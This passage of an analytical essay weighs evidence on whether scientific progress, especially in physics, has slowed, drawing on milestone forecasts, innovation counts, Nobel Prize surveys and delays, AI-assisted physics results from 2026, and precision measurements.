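Modis accepts that the milestones have crowded together but expects them to spread out again. To make a forecast, he defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The change that each brings is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it:

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

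Here ΔCᵢ is the change in what Modis calls complexity, I is the importance and ΔTᵢ is the number of years until the next milestone. Nobody has measured complexity separately, so a graph of it contains the same information as the list of dates.

Modis plots this change against each milestone's order in the sequence rather than against time. Events evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline would produce exponential growth on such a graph, and Modis reports that the milestones before the Renaissance follow a purely exponential trend. His forecast depends on whether the last few points fall below that trend.

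In 2002 he tried both an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic process. The logistic version fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. On the exponential trend, the next milestone would come about 13 years after the Internet, which he dated to 1995, and later ones would follow at intervals of roughly six years, three years and 17 months. On the logistic trend, the gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. According to his 2012 chapter, the exponential trend would have brought a new milestone every six days by 2022.

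Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, compared these forecasts with events. The exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. The logistic trend predicted the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

Modis then decided that AI had already arrived in 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. In his 2025 paper, he refits the curve to human milestones alone, using 128 entries, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. The new curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. His 2026 article keeps the date of about 2050.

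On Modis's own count, the exponential trend has clearly failed. It required at least five milestones between 1995 and 2023, and he recognises one. The logistic trend did better, but not by much on the first forecast alone. The exponential trend predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic trend 38, while the actual gap was 28. Modis also chose the milestones himself, both when he made the forecasts and when he judged them. A believer in the Singularity who counted the smartphone in 2007 and CRISPR gene editing in 2012 could defend the exponential trend for a while, but not once it required a milestone every six days.

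The evidence for a slowdown is also thin. The curve fits 13 values, but the first eight are close to zero because the gaps that follow them are so long. The shape of the peak therefore depends on the last five, with gaps of 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps are now shrinking more slowly, which could mean that change is near its peak. But people also need time to recognise a world-changing event, and hardly anyone would list two a month apart. Any such list would therefore show the gaps levelling off at a few decades, even if change were still accelerating.

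### Huebner's count of inventions per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, used a much longer list and reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by the world's population. He used the 7,198 entries since 1453, his date for the end of the Dark Ages, in *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans.

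Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each person would have ever more to build on, and the rate per person would rise exponentially. If technology had a limit, the rate would rise, peak about halfway there and fall again in a bell curve. Because population grew over the period, he adjusted the bell curve to become taller and narrower as population rises:

r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²)

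Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. The best fit to the yearly data gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The fitted curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events per year per billion people, and then falls throughout the twentieth century. The data themselves peak in the decade around 1845.

Huebner estimated from the area under the curve that humanity had reached 85% of the economic limit of technology by 2004 and would reach 95% by 2038. These figures depend on his choice of curve. A bell curve of this kind has a finite area, so fitting one always produces a limit, whether or not one exists.

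His main result is also compatible with a rising total. Huebner says that the twentieth century brought more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. His formula gives about 22 events a year for the whole world in 1873 and about 36 in 2000. Applied to Chollet's two periods, it gives roughly a third more events in 1940–1990 than in 1890–1940, but about a quarter fewer per person. These figures cover all of science and technology, so they are weak evidence about physics.

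Many people born in the twentieth century lived in poor countries where few had the chance to invent anything. To avoid this problem, Huebner also counted patents granted to US residents and divided them by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916. According to the magazine Reason (2005), it fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Huebner took the patents as further evidence of a limit, but a recovery of that size doesn't fit a bell curve well.

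Adler (2005) collected reactions to Huebner's list in the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation*. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary and said it had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The same objection applies to the far shorter lists behind Kurzweil's own chart. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation, only some of which had grown exponentially.

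John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change and expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed a growing share of progress. A modern car depends on a great deal of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture, and nobody records each improvement as an invention. Huebner answered that if historians of technology don't notice something, it is probably minor. This reply is weak because many small improvements could add up to a large one. But Smart offered no way to count them, so his objection is a reason to doubt the decline, not evidence that innovation has sped up.

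Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, agreed with Huebner that exponential growth couldn't last, but expected a long, slow decline rather than a sudden drop. Modis also described Huebner's finding as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That share could fall because population grew fastest where few people had the means to invent, even if inventing had become no harder.

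Recency bias can't easily explain the decline Huebner found, because it would add recent entries and make the rate rise. The chronology he used seems to favour recent events. It has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner points out that removing such repeats would make the decline steeper. However, a limit on space could produce a decline. If a chronology had about the same number of entries for every year, the number per person would fall as population grew, by 73% over the twentieth century.

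### A count from Wikipedia

In July 2026 the economists Buera, Kornejew and colleagues published a far larger count in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*. They used language models to find articles about technological innovations in the English Wikipedia, and then to record the year each innovation first worked, the country and the type of inventor. Their dataset contains 54,079 innovations up to 1999. They stopped there to give Wikipedia's editors time to catch up with recent inventions.

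They found that world innovations per person increased greatly over the very long run, with large differences between countries. The number per person in Britain was extraordinarily high during and after the first Industrial Revolution but has since stagnated. It declined noticeably in Germany and France after the Second World War, and rose for two centuries in the United States.

The series in the appendix that is most directly comparable with Huebner's shows the number of innovations worldwide over the previous 50 years, in total and per million people. The total rises sharply from the eighteenth century. The number per person also rises, but levels off in the second half of the twentieth century because, as Buera and colleagues explain, population growth caught up.

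| | Huebner | Buera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A printed chronology | English Wikipedia |
| Entries | 7,198 | 54,079 |
| World total per year | Higher in the 20th century than in the 19th | Rises sharply from the 18th century |
| World total per person | Peaks in 1873, then falls | Rises, then levels off after about 1950 |
| United States per person | Patents peak in 1916 | Innovations rise for two centuries |

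Both studies divide by world population, so their disagreement about the world must come mainly from what they count. Huebner's chronology covers science as well as technology and includes individual events such as shuttle missions. Buera and colleagues told the model to remove historical events, scientific theories and laws, natural phenomena, named infrastructure projects and minor product variants. The aeroplane therefore counts, but the Boeing 747 and the theory of relativity don't. If scientific discoveries made up a larger share of the chronology in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth, removing them would make the later period look better.

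Wikipedia also has a lower threshold for inclusion, because it has no page limit and its editors can add thousands of minor inventions that a printed book would leave out. They probably know more about the minor inventions of 1970 than about those of 1870, many of which have disappeared along with the trades that used them. This recency bias would raise the later figures.

Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents, but mostly by comparing countries with one another. Countries with many patents per person in 1970–1999 also tended to have many Wikipedia innovations, and English-speaking countries did not have an unfair advantage. An encyclopaedia could pass both tests and still cover the twentieth century much more thoroughly than the nineteenth. Dates are another source of error. The examples the economists checked include the high-pressure steam locomotive, dated 1836, although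 Richard Trevithick ran one in 1804. An error of that size matters little in a 50-year count unless such errors tend to go in one direction.

The 50-year window used by Buera and colleagues can't account for the disagreement. Adding up the previous 50 years would delay and somewhat flatten a peak in the 1870s, but Huebner's curve falls by more than 60% between 1873 and 2000, and a decline that large would still be visible.

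The two studies agree more closely about the late twentieth century. Huebner found that innovations per person fell, and Buera and colleagues found no further rise, even though their source probably favours recent inventions. Neither result supports the idea that inventiveness per person accelerated after 1950. But both studies show more innovations in total per year in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, so they don't support a claim that technology as a whole had slowed down.

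Neither count can settle the argument about physics. Buera and colleagues also listed mathematical discoveries, as an example of pure science, but decided against a list for physics, chemistry or biology. Discoveries in those fields include many natural objects, such as planets, compounds and species, and a total that counted each new planet the same as any other discovery would be hard to interpret. Comparing the physics of two periods requires judging how much each discovery matters.

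## Physicists' rankings of Nobel Prize discoveries

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen asked physicists to compare pairs of discoveries that had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and choose which had contributed more to scientific understanding. A pair might be the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading university departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen published the results in *The Atlantic* that November.

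They dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize, and covered the nine decades from 1901 to 1990, as the academic blog Nanopolitan (2018) noted. That range leaves out the major discoveries of the 1890s. Relativity is also missing, because Einstein won his prize for explaining the photoelectric effect. Both omissions make physics before 1940 look weaker than it was.

Few of the invited physicists took part. The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*, a hostile blog post, puts the number invited at 1,000, from 54 universities, which makes the response rate about 9%. Respondents received 20 pairs of discoveries each, or 1,860 in all, and they skipped about a quarter because they did not know one or both discoveries. The blog post suggests that a discovery unknown to a leading physicist is probably not very important. If so, leaving out those pairs made the decades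 with the most obscure winners look better than they should. The post also objects that hardly any pair had two judges, but that matters little here because each decade's score combines hundreds of answers.

### From pairs to a score for each decade

In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy explains that a decade's score is the probability that a respondent would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade. If respondents compared discoveries from the 1920s with discoveries from other decades 300 times and preferred the 1920s discovery 180 times, the 1920s would score 60%.

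Every win for one decade is a loss for another, so the scores average about 50% however good or bad physics was as a whole. They can still show a trend, because later decades would have won more often if discoveries had become steadily more important. But they can't show how large the change was. If every physicist thought each winner from the 1920s was more important than each winner from the 1970s, the 1920s would win every comparison between them, whether the physicists thought the earlier discoveries were slightly more important or a hundred times more important.

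Statisticians often turn results like these into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each discovery a weight, w:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If A has a 60% chance of beating B, A's weight is 1.5 times B's. That doesn't make A 50% more important, because the weights also depend on how much the judges agree. The logarithms of the weights would work equally well, as with ExpElo and Elo in chess.

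The scores are also fairly noisy. If all nine decades appeared equally often, each was in about 300 comparisons, and chance alone could move its score by about 6 percentage points either way. Two decades would need to differ by about 8 points before anyone could be confident that the gap was real. Each decade also has only around ten winners, so if one discovery lost every comparison instead of half, the decade's score would fall by about 5 points.

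### Physics declined, but chemistry and medicine did not

The first decade of the century scored poorly. Collison and Nielsen explain that the Nobel Committee was still working out what the prize was for, and mention an award for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. A golden age followed from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. Collison and Nielsen quote Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, as saying that in those years "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries", a remark UnHerd repeats. Scores fell afterwards, apart from a rise in the 1960s, and the graph ends with the 1980s.

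In chemistry and in physiology or medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century ranked higher than those from the first. Clancy sees no clear trend in either field after 1950.

Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* quotes Collison and Nielsen's conclusion, drawn from all three fields, that scientists are "producing the most important breakthroughs at a near-constant rate". Because the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science had become far less efficient.

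The physics result fits Chollet's suggestion of a slight slowdown after 1940. Three of the four decades before 1940 were part of the golden age, and no later decade matched it. The result fits a constant rate of progress less well, because the scores fell.

### The average winner and the total

The survey compares the average prizewinning discovery of one decade with that of another. It cannot measure how many important discoveries physicists made, because the prize rules limit the number of winners. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) explains that each year's physics prize can honour at most two contributions and three people, and that the committee cannot give it to institutions or to the dead.

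Collison and Nielsen's "near-constant rate" depends on the number of prizes as well as on the judgments of scientists. If physicists made ten discoveries of prizewinning quality in one decade and thirty equally important ones in a later decade, but the committee honoured ten from each, the two decades would tie in the survey.

Clancy replies that a larger pool should have produced better winners. The numbers of papers and scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, giving the committee more candidates, and the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one. If a later decade has ten times as many candidates as an earlier one, and their quality varies in the same way, the best candidate from the two decades has a ten in eleven chance of coming from the later one, because each candidate is equally likely to be the best. The survey shows no such advantage in any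 of the three fields after 1950, which suggests that the typical candidate had become less important.

This is a good argument for falling research productivity, although duplicated research would reduce the advantage of a larger workforce. But the argument depends on the committee still being able to recognise the best work. Gingras and Wallace, in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008), studied citations to laureates from 1901 to 2007. They write that it was fairly easy around 1910 to identify the most important scientists in a discipline, but that this had become much harder by the 1970s, as science grew and specialised. Future winners are now part of such a large group of prominent scientists that it is very hard to identify them from citation data. If the committee has the same difficulty, its average choice could get worse without any decline in the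 best physics.

The committee's preferences have also varied. A history of the prizes in Physics World raises the objection that the twentieth-century physics awards concentrated on atomic and nuclear physics and omitted most of geophysics and astrophysics. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* reports a similar pattern across science. In some specialities one in 1,000 publishing scientists may win a Nobel Prize, while in others nobody does. A decade whose best work was in a neglected speciality would therefore score badly in a ranking of prize-winning discoveries, however good that work was.

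Rankings made in hindsight favour founding discoveries. Physicists in 2018 could see about 90 years of results built on the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, but only about 30 years of results built on the work of the 1980s. They had also learned physics from textbooks that start with the early discoveries and treat later ones as applications or refinements. It is hard to say how much of quantum mechanics' lead comes from hindsight, because a discovery that makes many others possible really is more important.

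The results for chemistry and medicine show that hindsight doesn't always favour the earliest decades, but they don't rule out bias from hindsight. Respondents in every field may have preferred the period when the subject they learned took shape. Much of modern biology, for example, rests on the structure of DNA, which was discovered in 1953.

### The lengthening wait for a prize

Nobel committees now wait much longer to honour a discovery than they once did. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between each prizewinning discovery and its award.

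| Time from discovery to prize | Physics | Chemistry | Physiology or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, prizes before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Over 20 years, prizes before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Over 20 years, prizes after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

They arranged the delays between discovery and prize by year of award, so later prizes can't alter the earlier part of the trend. An exponential curve fitted the data better than a straight line. The delay grew by about 1.2% a year in physics, a rate that doubles it in 58 years, and by about 0.8% a year in the other two fields. If the trends continued, the average winner in physics or chemistry would be older than the American life expectancy by 2100. An average over the whole history of the prize doesn't show this growth. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*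 (2025) gives a mean delay of 18.2 years for 217 prizewinning physics papers.

Becattini and colleagues think that great discoveries have become less frequent. They reason that longer careers, longer training and growing numbers of scientists would affect all fields about equally, so something else must explain why the delay between discovery and prize has grown fastest in physics. One of them, Santo Fortunato, suggested to an editor at National Geographic that science was "scratching the bottom of the barrel", in remarks that appear in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*.

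The contrast between physics and medicine is less clear than this argument requires. The share of prizes for work more than 20 years old rose much more in physics. But the share for work less than 10 years old fell proportionally more in medicine, to a fifth of its earlier level, compared with a quarter in physics.

In *Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover*, the science journalist John Horgan (2014) takes the delay as support for the prediction in his 1996 book *The End of Science* that research would bring no more great revolutions. He admits that readers may "call it confirmation bias". He adds that recent physics prizes mostly honour contributions to established theories, and that the only exception in recent decades was the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

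The astrophysicist Martin Rees drew the opposite conclusion. He told Horgan that the delay might reflect "a growing backlog of potential winners", because more people than ever had done work as good as that of most earlier laureates. He conceded that particle physics might be in a lull.

A backlog would lengthen the delay. If three discoveries a year deserve a prize and the committee can honour only two, the queue grows by one a year. After 40 years, 40 discoveries are waiting, enough for 20 years of prizes. The committee also has a reason to honour its oldest candidates first, because the dead can't win. But a shortage of good recent work would lengthen the delay too, since the committee would go back to discoveries it had passed over. We therefore can't infer the cause from the delay alone.

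Becattini and colleagues note that the committee has honoured some recent discoveries quickly, such as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. They argue that if important discoveries were as frequent as ever, some would be as great as relativity, and the committee would be unlikely to keep those waiting behind lesser work. Clancy makes a related point about chemistry, where the 2020 prize was awarded for the gene-editing method CRISPR less than a decade after the main discoveries. These arguments weaken the backlog theory because they suggest that outstanding work can win a prize without a long wait. However, relativity itself never won a prize, so an equally great discovery could be missing from the list today.

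Some of the delay also comes from the time needed to test a theory. Peter Higgs and François Englert predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, experimenters found it in 2012, and the two theorists won the prize the following year. Delays like this suggest that discoveries have become harder to confirm, but not that there are fewer of them.

### Prizes for work done since 1990

Collison and Nielsen wrote that they didn't score the 1990s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize. They still thought the small number was a bad sign. The table updates the count to 2026. It leaves out prizes for work that began well before 1990, unless the main result came later.

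| Discovery | Main result | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in very cold gases | 1995 | 2001 |
| Graphene | 2004 | 2010 |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 | 2011 |
| Neutrinos change type, and so have mass | 1998–2001 | 2015 |
| Gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 |
| Planet orbiting a Sun-like star | 1995 | 2019 (shared) |
| Massive compact object at the centre of our galaxy | 1990s and 2000s | 2020 (shared) |
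| Light pulses lasting attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second) | 2001 | 2023 |
| High-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system | 2013 | 2026 |

The first five had won by the time the survey came out, so the figure of three was too low. It is correct for the 1990s alone, which may be what Collison and Nielsen meant. The total is now nine, or about 14 with borderline cases such as the satellite measurements of the cosmic microwave background in 1990–1992 and the bright blue LED.

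Even 14 is low by past standards. By 1986, the same number of years after 1950, the physics prize had gone to more than 20 discoveries made since 1950. Collison and Nielsen were therefore right that the committee had become slower to honour recent physics, although they undercounted the exceptions. A backlog of older discoveries awaiting the prize could still explain the difference.

The latest prize shows how much depends on the date assigned to a discovery. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) names Francis Halzen as the winner for his part in the IceCube observatory in Antarctica and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space. According to Fattaruso's *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2026), Halzen sketched the idea of using Antarctic ice as a detector in 1988, and IceCube made the first detections in 2013. The prize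 therefore came 38 years after the sketch but 13 years after the first detections. Using the earlier date would also remove this discovery from the count of work since 1990.

Recent prizes have also added discoveries from the 1980s. The 2024 prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on artificial neural networks, most of it from the first half of that decade. The 2025 prize was for experiments from 1984 and 1985 that *Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* describes as showing "macroscopic quantum mechanical tunnelling" in an electric circuit. Neither prize had been awarded when physicists answered the survey in 2018, so their score for the 1980s is based on an incomplete list, and nobody knows whether the additions would raise or lower it.

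### Chollet's density of significance

In the AI Podcast interview, recorded in September 2019, Chollet cited this survey as a measurement of the temporal density of significance. That density is the product of two quantities:

density = discoveries per year × average significance per discovery

Chollet argues that if the output of science grew exponentially, this density would too, through more discoveries, more important ones, or both. That is a reasonable test if significance can be added up. But the survey estimates only the average significance of prizewinning discoveries, and the prize rules largely fix how many there are. It also provides no units for adding discoveries together, since respondents only said which of two was more important.

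He also described the results inaccurately. In the AI Podcast interview, he says that experts rated each major discovery and that the graph was flat in physics, biology, medicine and other fields. In fact, the experts compared pairs of Nobel discoveries. The scores for physics fell after the 1930s, while those for chemistry and medicine were higher after 1950 than before. The survey still counts against rapid growth in the importance of the average prizewinning discovery, and the physics result supports his cautious 2012 remark better than it supports the flat curve he described in 2019.

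In his own account of diminishing returns, Chollet expects later researchers in a field to make smaller discoveries, but "probably a larger number" of them. Few small discoveries win Nobel Prizes, so if physics had moved in that direction, its survey scores would fall even if the total significance of its discoveries stayed the same or rose. Chollet thinks the combined significance of all papers would grow roughly linearly, but he calls this a guess.

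He also suggests that resource growth adjusts to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress and invest accordingly. If so, a flat curve would partly reflect how much society chose to spend on science, and we couldn't tell from it how fast science would have advanced with more spending.

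## The record of physics before and after 1940

Chollet's remark covered all of physics, including relativity and other work that never won a Nobel Prize. The two tables list the main results of his two periods. Physicists would dispute some entries, but hardly any would leave out relativity, quantum mechanics or the Standard Model.

| 1890–1940 | What it is |
|---|---|
| X-rays and radioactivity (1895–96) | Rays that pass through flesh, and atoms that give off radiation with no outside cause |
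| The electron (1897) | The first known particle smaller than an atom |
| Quantum mechanics (1900–1928) | The laws of atoms and particles, which give probabilities instead of certain outcomes |
| Relativity (1905 and 1915) | A theory in which times and lengths depend on motion, and gravity is the curvature of space and time |
| The atomic nucleus (1911) | A tiny core that holds nearly all of an atom's mass |
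| The expanding universe (1929) | Distant galaxies are moving away from us, the farthest ones fastest |
| Nuclear fission (1938) | Heavy nuclei can split and release energy |

| 1940–1990 | What it is |
|---|---|
| The transistor (1947) | A switch and amplifier made from a semiconductor |
| Renormalised quantum electrodynamics (1947–49) | A theory of light and electrons, with a method for removing the infinite answers it first gave |
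| The theory of superconductivity (1957) | Electrons in some cold metals form pairs and flow without resistance |
| The cosmic microwave background (1964–65) | Radiation left over from the Big Bang |
| The Standard Model (1960s and 1970s) | A theory of the known elementary particles and every force except gravity |
| The renormalisation group (1971) | A method for calculating how a system's behaviour changes with the scale at which one looks at it |
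| The quantum Hall effect (1980) | Electrical resistance in a thin layer changes in exact steps in a strong magnetic field |

The best-known results since 1990 come from experiments and observations. They include Nobel-winning discoveries about neutrinos, the expanding universe and gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), and the detection of the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. In theoretical physics, the largest new field is probably quantum information, the study of computing and communicating with quantum states.

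### Results obtained with AI in 2026

AI systems produced several results in theoretical physics in 2026, alongside more famous ones in mathematics. In February GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, that many physicists had expected would never occur. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), another OpenAI model then proved the formula. Its competitor Anthropic (2026) pointed out that physicists had chosen the problem and the conditions, and that the work would have been interesting even without a neat formula.

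In September Anthropic's model Claude set a record in a calculation that physicists had been extending for years. Physicists calculate how likely particles are to interact by adding a series of corrections called loops, and each further loop multiplies the work. For one standard problem, in a simplified theory used to test methods, a team led by Lance Dixon had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that Claude reached nine in a few days after a single prompt. It did the calculation in two independent ways, which cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each, and Dixon confirmed the result.

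The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel had set the challenge on his blog a month earlier. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) that he wanted a problem that seemed out of reach because of the computing it required. It needed much less than he expected. In *It Got to My Field* (von Hippel, 2026), he adds that the problem had "a clear recipe" from earlier papers, and that another group got most of the answer at about the same time with far less help from AI. He thinks the result is weak evidence about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

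Whether the ninth loop was fast progress depends on the metric. Dixon's team had added a loop every 2.4 years on average, and the ninth came three years after the eighth, so the record rose no faster than before. But measured by the time and money the last step took, progress was extraordinarily fast.

In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields in fusion reactors (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*). In December, Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (2026) described progress on the problem of finding a rigorous mathematical basis for the kind of theory used in the Standard Model.

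These results all work out consequences of existing theories. In a more ambitious paper of 25 November, a Stanford physicist who credited GPT-6 Astra claimed to have a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, rejected the claim. He had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to such a theory and check the paper against them. They found that the paper solved one of the 21 obstacles, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim works on a rival theory and had not checked every detail of the agents' report, but he knows the field and agreed with their main conclusion. He also thinks more false alarms are likely, because physicists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that mathematicians use to check proofs.

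### New laws and new explanations

Measured by new fundamental laws, physics advanced more between 1890 and 1940 than it has since. In 1890 physicists relied on Newton's laws for motion and gravity, and on Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light. By 1940 relativity had replaced Newton's account of space, time and gravity, and quantum mechanics had replaced his account of motion at small scales. Nobody has replaced either theory since, and the physicists who built the Standard Model worked within quantum mechanics and special relativity.

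We could instead count the forces for which physicists have an accurate quantum theory. In 1940 they had none, because quantum electrodynamics gave infinite answers beyond the simplest approximation and theories of the two nuclear forces were rough. By 1990 they had three, so by this measure physics progressed more after 1940. I think most physicists would still judge relativity and quantum mechanics more important, because the three later theories depend on them.

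Physics has done badly since 1990 on either count. The discovery that neutrinos have mass forced a change to the Standard Model, which had treated them as massless. The accelerating expansion of the universe surprised physicists, but they can describe it with a term Einstein added to his equations in 1917.

The range of phenomena that physicists explained in each period is harder to judge. Between 1925 and about 1940, they used quantum mechanics to explain the periodic table, chemical bonds, why some solids conduct electricity and how the Sun shines. After 1940 they explained superconductivity, which had been a mystery since 1911, and how stars make most of the chemical elements. They also showed that the hundreds of particles produced in accelerators are mostly combinations of a few quarks, and they explained why very different materials behave alike when they change from one state to another.

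A simple count of explained phenomena is probably slightly higher for 1940–1990 than for the earlier period. But nearly all the later explanations use quantum mechanics, so the earlier period is far ahead if a theory's creators get credit for everything it later explains. That rule can always be applied further back. Quantum mechanics grew out of nineteenth-century mechanics, so some of its credit would have to go to people who died before 1890.

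Measured by practical capability, physics clearly achieved more after 1940 than before. Before 1940 it led to medical X-rays, vacuum-tube electronics and the electron microscope. The next 50 years brought nuclear reactors and weapons, computer chips, lasers, magnetic resonance imaging and satellite navigation. Many of these inventions rest on earlier discoveries, so this metric mostly shows when people put physics to use and is a weaker measure of how fast physicists were learning.

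### Precision

The precision of measurements is the least subjective of the four metrics. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and Dirac's 1928 equation gives its strength as exactly 1 in natural units. According to *New Physics Searches Using Precision Spectroscopy* (2018), Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley found in the late 1940s that the magnet is slightly stronger, and Julian Schwinger explained most of the excess with the new quantum electrodynamics. The first three uncertainties below come from *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025), and the last comes from *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (Fan and Myers, 2022).

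| Method | Date reached | Relative uncertainty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from atoms in a magnetic field | 1954 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Free electrons moving in spirals | 1972 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 times |
| A single trapped electron | 1987 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² | 800 times |
| A single trapped electron in its lowest quantum states | 2022 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 33 times |

The uncertainty in measurements of the electron's magnetic moment fell tenfold about every five years between 1954 and 1987, but only about every 23 years between 1987 and 2022. By this metric, progress slowed sharply around 1990. The work also became much harder. The 1987 measurement remained the most precise for nearly two decades. Gerald Gabrielse's group began developing the next method in 1987 and first got it to work in 1999. It required cooling to less than 0.1 degrees above absolute zero, whereas earlier experiments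 had run at about 4 degrees.

The calculations also became harder. Schwinger's required a single Feynman diagram, a drawing that stands for one term in the sum, and gave the excess to within about 0.2%. To match today's measurement, theorists need a correction with 12,672 diagrams that changes the answer at around the thirteenth decimal place. This is a clear case of diminishing returns if we judge each step by how much it changes the answer. Progress continued when measured in decimal places, though the work required grew rapidly.

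Atomic clocks show no such slowdown. In the next table, the 1955 figure comes from the Science Museum Group's *Caesium atomic clock*, and the last figure comes from *Lu+ optical frequency references with accuracy verified at the 19th digit* (Arnold, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The others come from *Primary Atomic Frequency Standards at NIST* (Sullivan, Bergquist and colleagues, 2001), a history of the clocks at the US standards institute.

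| Clock | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|
| First atomic clock, based on ammonia, 1949 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| First caesium clock, 1955 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| NIST's best clock around 1990 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NIST's best clock in 2001 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Lutetium clock in Singapore, 2025 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A clock with the last of these uncertainties would take more than 260 billion years to gain or lose a second. Uncertainty fell tenfold about every eight years between 1949 and 1990, and about every six years after that. The small acceleration may not be real, because other countries sometimes had better clocks than NIST. Two lutetium clocks have also been shown to agree only to within 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, the limit of the comparison. With that more cautious figure, uncertainty fell tenfold about every seven years after 1990. Caution is reasonable because, as Arnold and colleagues note, clocks based on different elements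 have sometimes disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allow.

In the Centre for Quantum Technologies' *Singapore scientists build world's most accurate atomic clock* (2026), the researchers who built the lutetium clock say they chose the element because temperature and magnetic fields hardly affect it. Euronews' *Nuclear timekeeping* (2026) reported that teams in Austria and China took a different approach in October 2026, building the first clocks based on an atomic nucleus.

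The gains before 1940 were much smaller. By the Science Museum's figures, the quartz clocks of the 1930s were about ten times as accurate as the best pendulum clocks, and the caesium clock of 1955 was 30 times as accurate as the quartz clocks. Measured by precision, physics therefore progressed more in 1940–1990 than in 1890–1940. Since 1990, the precision of clocks has improved as fast as before or faster, while the precision of electron measurements has improved much more slowly.

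The energy of particle accelerators has followed a similar course to the electron measurements. The largest accelerator in 1939 accelerated particles to about 16 million electronvolts. Around 1990 the record collision energy was 1.8 trillion electronvolts, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva now reaches 13.6 trillion. Energies therefore rose roughly 100,000 times in the first 50 years and less than eight times since. Astronomers have done better, because they can now detect gravitational waves and high-energy neutrinos from space as well as light.

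### When did a discovery happen?

Many discoveries have two dates, one for the theory and one for the observation. The Higgs boson falls in 1940–1990 if we date it by its prediction and in the present period if we date it by its detection. The table shows six discoveries whose two dates fall in different periods.

| Discovery | Theory | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 |
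| Bose–Einstein condensation | 1925 | 1995 |
| The neutrino | 1930 | 1956 |
| Neutron stars | 1934 | 1967 |
| Superconductivity | 1957 | 1911 |
| The Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 |

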